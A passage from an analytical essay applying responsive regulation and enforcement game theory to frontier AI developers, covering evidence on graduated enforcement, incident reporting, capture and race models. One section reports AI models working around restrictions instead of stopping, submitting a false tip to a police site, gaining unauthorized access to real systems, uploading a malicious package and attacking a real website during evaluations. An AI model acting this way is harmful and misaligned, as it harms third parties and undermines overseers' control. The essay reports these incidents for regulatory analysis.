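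The last paragraph of the 1992 chapter adds offences too lucrative to deter, and again prescribes incapacitation. *Regulatory Capitalism* calls this problem the deterrence trap. Suppose a violation would earn a firm $1 billion and the chance of detection is one in ten. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the firm is worth only $5 billion, it could not pay a fine that large.

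Taking away the firm's licence would not deter it either, because the firm still cannot lose more than it is worth. Incapacitation would only prevent later violations, which may be enough for a price-fixing cartel but is much less useful if the first violation does most of the harm.

Ayres and Braithwaite also expected persuasion to fail when a firm that cares only about profit will meet the regulator just once, as when a person breaks customs rules in a foreign country. Such a firm "will cheat every time". They still thought that punishing every offence in one-off encounters would be too expensive, except for the most serious ones. For lesser offences, the state may do better by asking people to put things right, since some of them will. Their reasoning allows automatic punishment when an offence is both serious and unlikely to recur between the same two parties.

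### When may a regulator skip the base?

In his later work, Braithwaite describes starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption that a regulator may override only with good reason. He argues in his 2005 paper that even when a company flouts the safety rules for a nuclear power plant and puts thousands of lives at risk, it is better to begin with dialogue unless there are "compelling reasons" not to. This is partly because people are more likely to accept coercion as fair, and so to comply, if officials have tried talking first.

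*Regulatory Capitalism* repeats the passage and adds two examples of compelling reasons. The police may have to shoot a man who has killed one hostage and is threatening to kill another. A court should lock up an offender who vows during the criminal process to go after the victim again and kill her. Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite's exceptions are child abuse and a toxic discharge. In all four cases, somebody has already done serious harm and is either still doing it or threatening to do more.

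None of these examples covers a company that has skipped a safety test and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. Braithwaite does not define "compelling reasons", so a regulator could argue that the risk of a catastrophe is one. But the nuclear example counts against that reading, because Braithwaite still starts with a conversation there even though thousands of lives are at risk.

Braithwaite's 2011 lecture *The Essence of Responsive Regulation* puts still more weight on cooperation. According to its abstract, an agency that can escalate to tough enforcement can spend most of its time helping firms improve. The lecture pairs the pyramid of sanctions with a pyramid of supports, which rewards firms for doing better than the law requires. Ivec and Braithwaite list its nine principles for regulators. One is to signal severe sanctions without threatening them and to use them only as a last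 resort. Another is to think in context rather than impose a preconceived theory. That might justify starting higher up the pyramid, but none of the nine specifies when to do so.

Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, qualifies the claim that a tough sanction at the top of the pyramid pushes cases down to the base. He argues that the top sanction can be counterproductive when it is violence. This matters for policing and war, but it does not weaken the case for an agency that can halt a product or revoke a licence.

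### A mission that rewards speed

The claim that tit-for-tat suits every kind of firm depends on what responsible managers feel responsible for. Ayres and Braithwaite say persuasion works best with people who believe in a higher calling than making money. In their examples, the calling and the rule required the same conduct. A nurse who loved her residents did not want to tie them to chairs, so an inspector could appeal to her conscience and expect her to follow the rule more closely.

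Suppose the managers of an AI company sincerely believe that their technology will cure diseases and that people die with every month of delay. Or suppose they believe the world is safer if a careful company like theirs stays ahead of reckless rivals. Either belief would give them a sense of responsibility and a reason to skip a slow safety test, so appealing to their conscience may strengthen their resolve to go ahead.

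Penalties would also work less well on such a company. In Scholz's pollution example, a firm complied if its discount parameter was above 0.5. If evasion were worth an extra $500,000 to the firm because of its mission, the threshold would rise to 0.75. At an extra $1 million, the threshold would reach 1, and the firm would not comply however much it cared about the future. Managers who think they are saving lives would probably resent punishment at least as much as Braithwaite's nurses did. The company could defy the regulator out of good motives, like the nursing home owners who preferred to close.

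Persuasion could still work if the disagreement is about facts. A regulator might convince the managers that a model would destroy everything they hope to achieve if it helped someone make a biological weapon. It is harder to talk them out of a fear of rivals, because that fear may be correct. If one company stops to run its tests, its competitors may keep going. A regulator can address this only by using the industry-wide pyramid to hold all of them to the same rule.

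For some rules, the economic and social arguments still lead to the same advice. Reporting an incident on time hardly slows a company down, and letting intruders steal a dangerous model serves no sincere mission. The arguments conflict over the skipped safety test, where obeying the rule takes time. There the inspector does need to know what the managers want, because a merely greedy company and one that believes it is saving the world may respond differently to the same fine.

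## Does graduated enforcement work in the industries where it has been studied?

Nearly thirty years after the 1992 book, van der Heijden wrote that researchers still did not know whether responsive regulation outperforms strict government rules or a free market, or where it works best. His review started from 1,012 journal articles, but only 65 assessed how well the theory performs, and only 30 of those relied on direct observation.

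The findings are hard to combine because the studies test different things. Some test whether inspectors respond to a firm's conduct as Ayres and Braithwaite advised, some whether firms notice, and some whether firms comply more as a result. An inspector can escalate and forgive as advised while the firm sees only hostility, and a firm can improve for reasons unrelated to the inspector.

### Do inspectors follow the pyramid?

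In the best-known test, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how they and Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, had reacted to each other during investigations. Nielsen and Parker found little evidence of tit-for-tat. But they measured only the firms' perceptions, so the agency may have hardened or softened its approach in ways the firms missed.

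Mascini and van Wijk (2008) avoided this problem by observing inspectors at work. For their Dutch study, *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* ("That's just how fish smells"), van Wijk accompanied 17 food inspectors on visits to 106 businesses. The inspectors' agency had officially adopted responsive regulation, but they disagreed about the firms they were supposed to respond to. Eight thought that bad businesses outnumbered good ones, four thought the opposite, and three thought the numbers were about equal.

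The inspectors also disagreed about how to respond. In a training exercise, 23 inspectors from two teams judged the same invented cases. For one case they proposed 11 different responses, from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. One team imposed a fine in 86 percent of cases and the other in 26 percent. When the two teams worked opposite sides of a summer food festival, one issued many fines while the other mostly gave advice. The teams disagreed about whether restaurants could keep Peking duck outside the refrigerator, and the owner of one Chinese restaurant asked an arriving inspector which team he was from.

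That owner had learned to predict the regulator's treatment from the inspector's team rather than from his own conduct. In Scholz's model, a firm complies because evasion now will bring strict treatment later. If the treatment depends on which inspector visits, the firm has less reason to care about its record.

Some inspectors thought they should escalate to a fine but didn't, because they expected the office that reviewed fines to decide that the evidence was too weak or the violation not serious enough. One strict inspector avoided restaurants that sold Peking duck because the rule on it was so unclear. Other inspectors felt obliged to impose fines that they expected to backfire.

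Mascini and van Wijk cite earlier research with similar results. Wilthagen found that labor inspectors sometimes avoided punishing uncooperative firms because they dreaded the tension it would cause. Hawkins found that workplace inspectors prosecuted long-term health risks much less often than violations that had led to identifiable accidents. The inspectors believed the health risks did workers more harm, but these risks were harder to prove in court. An AI regulator could be similarly reluctant to punish a company for skipping a safety test, since there would be no victim to point to and the company could dispute whether the test would have found anything.

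Agencies can also adopt the pyramid as policy but ignore its central idea. According to Mascini and van Wijk, a 2007 study by van de Bunt and colleagues found that several Dutch regulators with the pyramid in their official policy took no account of offenders' attitudes or motives, and set fines mainly by the seriousness, duration and harm of the violation. Ranking the sanctions can also be difficult. *Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramid between theory and evidence*, a study of individual inspectors' decisions, found that the proper weight of each measure was much harder to determine, and varied more between sectors, than the theory suggests.

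*Responsive regulation (3)*, a post on van der Heijden's blog Regulatory Frontlines, describes a 2019 study by Zhu and Chertow of new energy efficiency rules in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, where local officials reversed the pyramid's order. They began with formal, coercive enforcement, which made it clear to firms that the rules were now in force. They became more flexible once they had learned which firms were willing to comply and how they planned to do it. This single example doesn't test the approach against starting low, but it suggests that a regulator may have reason to start higher up when the rules are new and the firms are unfamiliar, as is the case with AI.

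### Do firms notice?

When Dutch inspectors did try persuasion, business owners often saw it as punishment. The inspection of one snack bar was friendly until the owner was fined for exceeding a temperature limit. He then ranted against the agency and the rule of law. The owner of a pancake restaurant received mostly explanation and advice, along with one warning, but she said afterwards that the visit had damaged her relationship with the whole agency, and her family's firm filed a complaint.

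Some owners did not understand the inspector. A Turkish shopkeeper nodded through a long explanation of how to store perishable food, and the inspector left satisfied. Van Wijk came back the next day with a questionnaire and found that the man spoke no Dutch and had changed nothing.

Mascini and van Wijk conclude in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009), the English account of the research, that firms tend to see enforcement as more coercive than inspectors intend. This makes tit-for-tat riskier. A firm that mistakes advice for an attack may resist, giving the inspector a reason to escalate. This could start the kind of cycle that trapped tit-for-tat and JOSS in Axelrod's first tournament. In the Dutch article, they suggest that inspectors might sometimes do better not to answer hostility in kind, though they admit that unwilling firms could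 take advantage.

AI companies employ lawyers and policy staff, so they are unlikely to misunderstand a regulator as the shopkeeper did. The ACCC research is a closer comparison because it covered large businesses. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) describes the survey, which went to 2,321 of Australia's largest companies in 2004 and 2005 and drew 999 usable replies, a 43 percent response rate. The survey asked how likely and severe enforcement was, whether the agency was fair and accommodating, and whether it concentrated on problems that mattered.

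Ayres and Braithwaite wanted firms to see a regulator as both tough and fair. Only 19 percent of the firms that Parker and Nielsen could classify saw the ACCC this way. Another 46 percent saw it as threatening but not very fair or flexible, and 35 percent saw it as fair but not much of a threat.

All three groups of firms, even the one with the best opinion of the ACCC, gave it low marks for forgiveness. The survey asked whether the agency would revise a bad opinion of a company, and whether it would consider options other than court once it had formed an initial view that the company had committed an offence. A firm that does not expect forgiveness has less reason to reform after a violation.

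The ACCC may have been an unusually hard case for the pyramid, which calls for regulators to keep punishment in the background. Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC until 2003, publicized its enforcement aggressively, and some lawyers complained that it took companies to court for attention. But Parker and Nielsen report that firms had broadly similar opinions of other national regulators, including the Australian Taxation Office, an early adopter of the pyramid.

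### Does compliance improve?

Where the ACCC did seem to play tit-for-tat, Nielsen and Parker found a little evidence that it improved firms' behavior, but none that it improved their attitudes. They also tested a version of the theory based on restorative justice, in which the two sides discuss the harm and how to repair it, and found better attitudes but no better behavior. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped that one strategy would improve both.

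Parker and Nielsen then asked whether a firm's opinion of the regulator affected what its managers did to ensure compliance, or any of three attitudes: a sense of duty to obey the law, "game-playing" (molding the law to one's own purposes) and resistance to the agency. The table compares the other two groups with firms that saw the ACCC as threatening. The figures are standardized regression coefficients, where zero means no difference, adjusted for company size, resources, management style and past contact with the agency.

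| How the firm saw the ACCC | Compliance management | Duty to obey | Game-playing | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair but unthreatening | Lower (−0.16) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Tough and fair | No clear difference | Higher (0.16) | Lower (−0.14) | Lower (−0.22) |

These results support the theory's warning against relying on persuasion alone. Firms that saw the agency as fair but unthreatening did less to manage compliance, and their attitudes were no better. Firms that saw it as tough and fair had better attitudes than those that only felt threatened, but they did not do significantly more to comply.

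All these differences are small. The three-way grouping alone explained 8 percent of the variation in compliance management, and adding the firms' own characteristics raised this to 36 percent. Resources mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.37. Better-resourced firms did more to comply, but they also resisted the agency more, possibly because they had in-house lawyers. Large AI developers would probably fit both descriptions.

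Two other results fit poorly with Ayres and Braithwaite's account. They worried that a visible threat would weaken people's sense of duty, but firms that thought enforcement was more likely and more severe felt more duty to obey. Firms that thought the agency was more willing to change its mind did slightly less to comply, whereas one would expect them to do more if forgiveness encourages reform. Neither result is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the survey recorded opinions and practices at a single time. It also relied on companies' own descriptions of their compliance systems and did not count violations.

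There is more research on deterring corporate crime in general. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and only in some types of study. Mixtures deterred them consistently. They liken these mixtures to responsive regulation, and Braithwaite lists the review on his website as evidence that the theory works.

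That is too generous, because an agency can use several measures without escalating from one to the next. It could, for example, inspect, warn and fine every firm on the same day. The review shows that agencies probably need more than one tool, but it does not show that they should start with the gentlest.

The effect is also small. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), averaged six results for companies and found a correlation of 0.114 between combined measures and lower offending, which would account for about 1.3 percent of the variation. All six compared companies at one point in time, so they cannot show that the measures came before the lower offending. Punitive sanctions alone had no consistent effect. Across the whole review, only 4 of 25 average effects were statistically significant, and the weakest research designs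 tended to produce the most favorable results.

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which appraises such reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the later one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) welcomes the later review as long overdue but acknowledges that the underlying studies had limits. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) describes a planned update, which 3ie lists as ongoing.

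The most favorable field evidence comes from the Australian stock market, where listed companies must promptly disclose news that could affect their share price. Choi's 2015 doctoral thesis, *The role of enforcement strategy in disclosure regulations*, examined what happened after the Australian regulator adopted responsive enforcement. Analysts' forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another. Compared with New Zealand, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed and trading increased. One would expect both changes if companies were disclosing more.

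The comparison with New Zealand makes this design stronger than a single survey, because it helps to separate the effects of the new strategy from those of changes that affected both markets. But Choi inferred compliance from the behavior of analysts and traders rather than from observed violations. Any other change that occurred only in Australia at about the same time could also have produced the same pattern. Braithwaite's list of supporting evidence also includes a working paper on the same subject, Choi, Chen and colleagues' *Responsive Enforcement Strategy and Corporate Compliance with Disclosure Regulations* (2016).

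### Why the pyramid spread anyway

Governments adopted the pyramid for reasons other than evidence that it worked. Mascini points out that it became popular even though gradual escalation had proved difficult in practice. He thinks it appealed to inspectors who wanted professional autonomy and to scholars because it offered a practical way to improve regulation. It also suited a political climate in which people preferred to treat the regulation of capitalism as a technical matter. In his view, researchers consequently neglected the moral and political questions about capitalist economies that Ayres and Braithwaite had cared about most.

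The theory's vagueness may also have helped it spread. Mascini and van Wijk note that, under the theory, inspectors should keep escalating until a firm gives in, but should also be patient and forgive at the first sign of goodwill. The theory includes no method for reconciling the two. An agency can therefore describe almost any sequence of warnings and fines as responsive, which makes the theory easy to adopt and hard to test.

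Mascini's explanation means that an AI regulator should not take the number of agencies using the pyramid as evidence that it works. It does not show that the pyramid is wrong, since agencies can adopt a good idea for bad reasons.

### When firms think the law is right

The results may be mixed partly because tit-for-tat enforcement depends on what firms think of the law. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, argues that it is most likely to succeed where the law matches the morality of the people it governs. Persuasion appeals to people's sense of obligation, and they feel little obligation to follow a rule they think is pointless. They may also see punishment for breaking it as mere force.

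Gezelius distinguishes three kinds of agreement with the law. People may support what it requires, accept the legislature's authority to require it, and agree with how it assigns blame. He treats these as features of a whole community that government institutions can help to build, not just as attitudes of individual managers. Regulators therefore need to be able to bring law and morality closer together, which requires more competence from inspectors.

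This is a hypothesis based on earlier theory and ethnographic research, and Gezelius does not claim that tit-for-tat fails everywhere else. The ACCC survey partly supports it. Firms that thought the agency understood business and tackled important problems felt a stronger duty to obey and resisted less. But they did no more than other firms to manage compliance, so legitimacy may improve attitudes without changing practice much.

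For AI developers, agreement about blame may be the hardest to achieve. Few people in the industry would defend a company that let intruders steal a dangerous model. But if a company skips a safety test and the model turns out to be harmless, the law may treat the omission as a serious violation while engineers there and at other companies regard the test as a formality. A regulator would then have to persuade them that taking the risk was wrong even though no harm resulted.

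### Small violations and rare disasters

Almost all of this evidence concerns violations that are common, small and repairable. A restaurant can refrigerate its duck, and a company can correct a misleading advertisement or publish news it should have released earlier. Simpson and colleagues' definition of corporate crime includes workplace offences that injure or kill people, but it also includes failing to submit a report. Their comparison of types of offence gave no clear result.

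The research is therefore a reasonable guide to late incident reports, but it offers very little evidence about the theft of a dangerous model. If the same carelessness caused both, reducing small violations might also prevent the disaster, but none of these studies tested that. Hawkins's research suggests it might not, because inspectors can diligently pursue violations that are easy to prove while neglecting the ones they consider more harmful.

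Researchers could not easily fill the gap by studying AI companies either. A simple comparison would need about 600 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.114, and there are only about five to eight large frontier developers.

A good safety record would not settle the question either. Suppose eight developers operate under a gentle regulator for ten years without a disaster. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record would be compatible with a yearly disaster risk of up to 3.7 percent for each company. At that upper limit, if the companies' risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in the industry would be about 26 percent every year.

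## Do regulators and AI developers meet often enough, and see enough, for tit-for-tat?

There are only five to eight large frontier developers. This makes enforcement hard to study, but the theory predicts cooperation in such an industry because an agency that oversees a few companies in one line of business meets each of them repeatedly. Leading developers also release new models several times a year, so a regulator that looked at every release would see each company more often than Australian inspectors saw a nursing home.

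### The record of contact

Some of this contact already happens. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is how the base of the pyramid should work, but the agreements are voluntary, and the center cannot escalate by punishing a company that ignores it.

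Contact in Europe is more formal. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a risk report on each of these models around the time of its release, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

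California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to submit the incident reports described earlier. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also give the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

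The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had no routine contact of this kind. In 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

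This is a lot of contact, but not necessarily a repeated game. In Scholz's model, the same agency sees a firm's lapse and treats the firm differently next time. In the United States, different bodies do these jobs. The federal center tests models, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the state's attorney general sues, and the FTC investigates under a different law. A company could meet officials every month without its conduct at one meeting affecting its treatment at the next. The European Commission comes closest to Scholz's single agency, but it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

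### How likely must the next round be?

Scholz's figures for a polluting firm can show how much depends on whether the firm expects another round. Two of the four costs are his rough estimates from real pollution cases and the other two are hypothetical, so the results illustrate the logic but are not estimates for AI companies.

In Scholz's example, where w is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the firm keeps complying as long as the chance that the game ends after each round is below 37.5 percent. The margin is wide, but it depends on evasion costing the firm $1 million, half as much as complying.

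Suppose evading costs only $0.5 million, perhaps because a firm that skips a step gets its product to market sooner. The threshold is then 0.75, as in the earlier example of a company with a mission. A 10 percent chance of no next round lowers w to 0.72, which is below the threshold, so the firm stops complying. If evading costs nothing, the firm won't comply however much it values future rounds.

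More frequent meetings widen the margin. A firm that values a dollar next year at 80 cents values a dollar in three months at about 95 cents, so its w is higher if it meets the agency every quarter rather than every year.

| Cost of evading a flexible agency | Threshold for w | Highest chance of no next round the firm can expect and still comply (yearly rounds) | The same, with three-month rounds |
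|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5 | 37.5% | 47% |
| $0.5 million | 0.75 | 6.25% | 21% |
| Nothing | 1 | Never complies steadily | Never complies steadily |

When evasion is free and w is 0.8, the firm pays least by evading every other round. This costs it $8.9 million in today's money, compared with $10 million for always complying and $12 million for always evading. An AI company following this policy would skip a safety test for one release, accept strict treatment and comply fully for the next, and skip the test again once the agency had forgiven it.

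Under tit-for-tat, the firm can gain by cheating whenever the agency relaxes, because the agency forgives after a single round of good behavior. If the agency stayed strict for two rounds after each lapse, this strategy would cost the firm $11.8 million, and steady compliance would again be cheapest. In this example the agency forgives too quickly, and more patience on its part makes the problem worse. That counts against the advice to de-escalate at the first opportunity, at least for violations that save a firm a lot of money.

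### When the violation itself can end the game

An AI company's violation could itself end the game. It might make the company so dominant that no government dares to be strict with it afterwards, or it might cause a disaster that closes the company. The analysis so far has assumed that the firm's actions don't affect the chance that the game ends.

Scholz's payoffs cannot be used unchanged when the game can end, because all of them are costs. If the company's payoff is set to zero once the game ends, going bankrupt looks better than complying, or than any other result. The calculation has to include what the company owns, or has lost, when the game ends.

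With Scholz's original costs and a w of 0.8, complying forever costs the firm $10 million in today's money. Violating once and then returning to compliance costs $1 million now plus a total of $12 million from next year on, valued as of next year, which comes to $10.6 million today. Violating costs $0.6 million more, so the firm complies.

Now let the violation have a chance a of winning a prize worth W and freeing the firm from regulation, and a chance b of destroying a business worth V. Both values are in millions of dollars as of next year. The violation pays when

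a(W + 12) > 0.75 + b(V − 12)

The 12 is the future cost of regulation, which the firm avoids if the game ends either way. The 0.75 is the original $0.6 million loss in next year's money.

If the prize is worth $100 million and there is no risk of disaster, the violation pays once the chance of winning exceeds about 0.7 percent. A risk of ruin makes violating less attractive. With no prize, a 1 percent chance of losing a $100 million business raises the expected loss of a violation from $0.6 million to $1.3 million. But if the same violation also has a 2 percent chance of winning the prize, the company has an expected gain of about $0.5 million and goes ahead. The formula does not count the harm that the disaster would do to everyone else.

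The risk of being shut down by a rival's accident also gives a careful company less reason to stay careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the entire sector, as the 1979 reactor accident did lasting damage to American nuclear power. The earlier example of eight developers allowed up to a 26 percent chance each year of a disaster somewhere in the industry. If one disaster would close all eight companies, a 26 percent chance would lower each company's w from 0.8 to 0.59. They would still comply under Scholz's original costs, but not if evading cost $0.5 million.

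### How soon does anyone find out?

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

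Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

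More serious cases had come out in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models including Claude Mythos 5 had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's own search found that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

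Anthropic disclosed all these cases itself. The police had the false tip in their system for almost twelve weeks and apparently did not know that an AI had written it. An inspector reading transcripts at random would have had almost no chance of finding four incidents among 481 million. Anthropic acted as a cooperative firm should, but a company with something to hide could have kept quiet for longer.

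By Scholz's measure, 81 days is a short delay. It lowers the value of a future dollar only to about 95 cents, so a firm that expects to be found out within three months should be easy to deter. But a lot can happen in AI in that time. If a company releases a model every three months, a regulator who takes 81 days to learn of a skipped test finds out just before the next model comes out. By then, the company has had most of a product cycle to win customers with the untested model.

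### What each channel would catch

Incident reports work best for the mildest of the three test cases. If a company files a report ten days late and gives honest dates, the report shows that it is late. But the deadline under SB 53 runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so it doesn't limit how long discovery can take. A company that searches its records less thoroughly will also have fewer incidents to report.

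Reports help much less when a dangerous model is stolen. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state might not learn of a theft until it was too late to act. The European code covers serious security breaches and gives companies five days to report them, but a company has to notice a breach first.

A skipped safety test does not count as an incident, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. A company that skipped a test would therefore have to admit it, write something vague or lie, and only someone who saw the underlying work could tell which it had done.

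Outside auditors could see a developer's internal work if the company let them in. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The European code generally expects independent evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suggest embedding evaluators in the company, such as staff of the research organization METR, to follow its internal work before anything is released. But outsiders can also introduce errors. In the Anthropic cases, all four incidents occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner had built.

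Auditors also need to look at more than the formal test. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated firms that learn by trial and error which conduct is most profitable. When the rules were precise enough for a computer to check, the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. Updating the rules in the ordinary way barely changed this. Updating them in a way that also checked for actual harm worked better, without more audits. The firms were synthetic and had nothing to do with AI, so the simulation shows only that such gaming can arise, not how common it would be.

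The regulator's remaining source of information is the staff. Nursing home inspectors relied on tip-offs, and anyone who worked in a home could see a resident tied to a chair. In an AI company, perhaps a dozen people know whether a particular test was run properly. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who report serious dangers if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Those protections don't cover the staff of an outside contractor like the one that built Anthropic's tests.

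### Capture, and a third party at the table

The contact that makes cooperation possible also makes it easier for companies to win officials over, a problem Ayres and Braithwaite take up in the chapter after *The Benign Big Gun*. The Australian study of 96 agencies also found more cooperative enforcement where many inspectors came from the regulated industry. Such inspectors might cooperate well because they expect to keep meeting the same people, or they might simply take the industry's side. Ayres and Braithwaite compare companies winning officials over to police corruption. Investigators look for corruption in squads that deal with the same gamblers and drug traffickers for years, because both sides have time to learn whom they can trust with a bribe.

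AI regulators are at risk of capture by the companies they oversee, even if nobody is corrupt. Few people outside those companies understand the most capable models, so agencies will hire from the companies and lose staff to them. An agency that depends on companies to grant access voluntarily also has a reason not to embarrass them.

In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of capture, the more a firm gains from cheating, the less weight an agency has to give the firm's interests before it stops retaliating. The weight runs from 0, where the agency considers only the public's interests, to 1, where it considers only the firm's. Suppose that when a firm cheats a flexible agency, the public loses $4 million and the firm loses $1 million, and that when the agency and the firm fight, the public and the firm each lose $3 million. The agency then stops retaliating once the weight passes one third. If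 the firm instead gains $100 million from cheating, a weight of about 1 percent is enough.

Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three kinds of capture, one of which leaves everyone better off. In that kind, an official who cares somewhat about the firm does not harass it once it has complied. The official would not, for example, insist on a pointless test after the company has run a better one. In the other two kinds, the agency tolerates cheating, either by a firm that used to cooperate or by one it used to fight. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted agencies to train officials to see harassing a cooperative firm as just as unprofessional as ignoring a cheat.

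Ayres and Braithwaite's main remedy was "tripartism", which brings a public interest group into enforcement. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The firm then has to win over both the group and the regulator, and the group can punish the firm if the regulator will not. Because groups can be captured too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups ready to replace the one taking part. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting and can pursue the case if the inspector drops it.

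For AI developers, the right to information is the hardest to grant, because a detailed report on how a model helps someone make a biological weapon is itself dangerous, and it is more likely to leak the more groups receive it. A union representative, by contrast, can safely know which machine lacks a guard. Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that tripartism fails if the weaker party has no power base or source of information. An organization like METR can have access and expertise but no right to sue, while an advocacy group may be able to sue but not know what happened inside the company.

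Businesses and trade associations, as well as charities, could serve as the third party. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that the car rental trade association could be a suitable watchdog for a consumer protection law on car quality. Large corporate customers could do the same for some AI risks, though they have less reason to care about a stolen model than about an unreliable one. Rival developers know the most, but they would gain from harassing a competitor.

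### What game models of AI regulation find

Scholz assumed that the agency was willing to retaliate. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) asked in *Trust AI Regulation?* whether a self-interested regulator would be. In their model, a user, an AI developer and a regulator meet at random. The user decides whether to trust the system, the developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them. Members of each group gradually copy whichever behavior is most successful.

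If a share x of users trust AI and a share y of developers comply, enforcing changes a regulator's payoff by −c − x(1 − y)v, where c is the cost of monitoring and v is the cost of punishing a violator. This change is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying, no matter how severe the punishment would have been.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government pays regulators a reward for each violator they catch, which restores some enforcement. But when every developer complies, regulators earn no rewards and still bear the cost of monitoring, so they have a reason to stop. In the second, users check regulators' records and trust AI only when enforcement is good. Since regulators in the model earn their funding when people use AI, this can keep them monitoring even if every developer complies, provided that monitoring costs less than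 the funding they earn.

These findings fit private auditors better than a government agency. Auditors compete, copy one another and depend on business, whereas there is only one European Commission. The model also includes only one-off meetings, so it leaves out the repeated meetings that were Scholz's reason for expecting cooperation.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the same three roles to two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Both tended to be more distrustful than the theory predicts, and whether checking regulators' records helped depended on the model. These results are weak evidence about human officials. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models playing a similar development game followed more extreme policies than people did. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), the same parties meet repeatedly, and stronger punishment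 makes safe development more attractive, but those parties are users and developers, and the regulator is a fixed part of their environment.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play the development game as a race. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

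Participants made no fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. In an analysis of 338 people, however, participants were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their rival had just made one, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they need repeating. But if companies behave the same way, each is already playing something like tit-for-tat with its rivals. If a regulator forgives one company for skipping a test, its rivals might then skip tests too, even if the regulator has handled that company exactly as Ayres and Braithwaite advise.

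Rivalry can also produce restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when that risk is low. When it is high, a company does better not to race at full speed even if its rival does, and both can hold back to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, they can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

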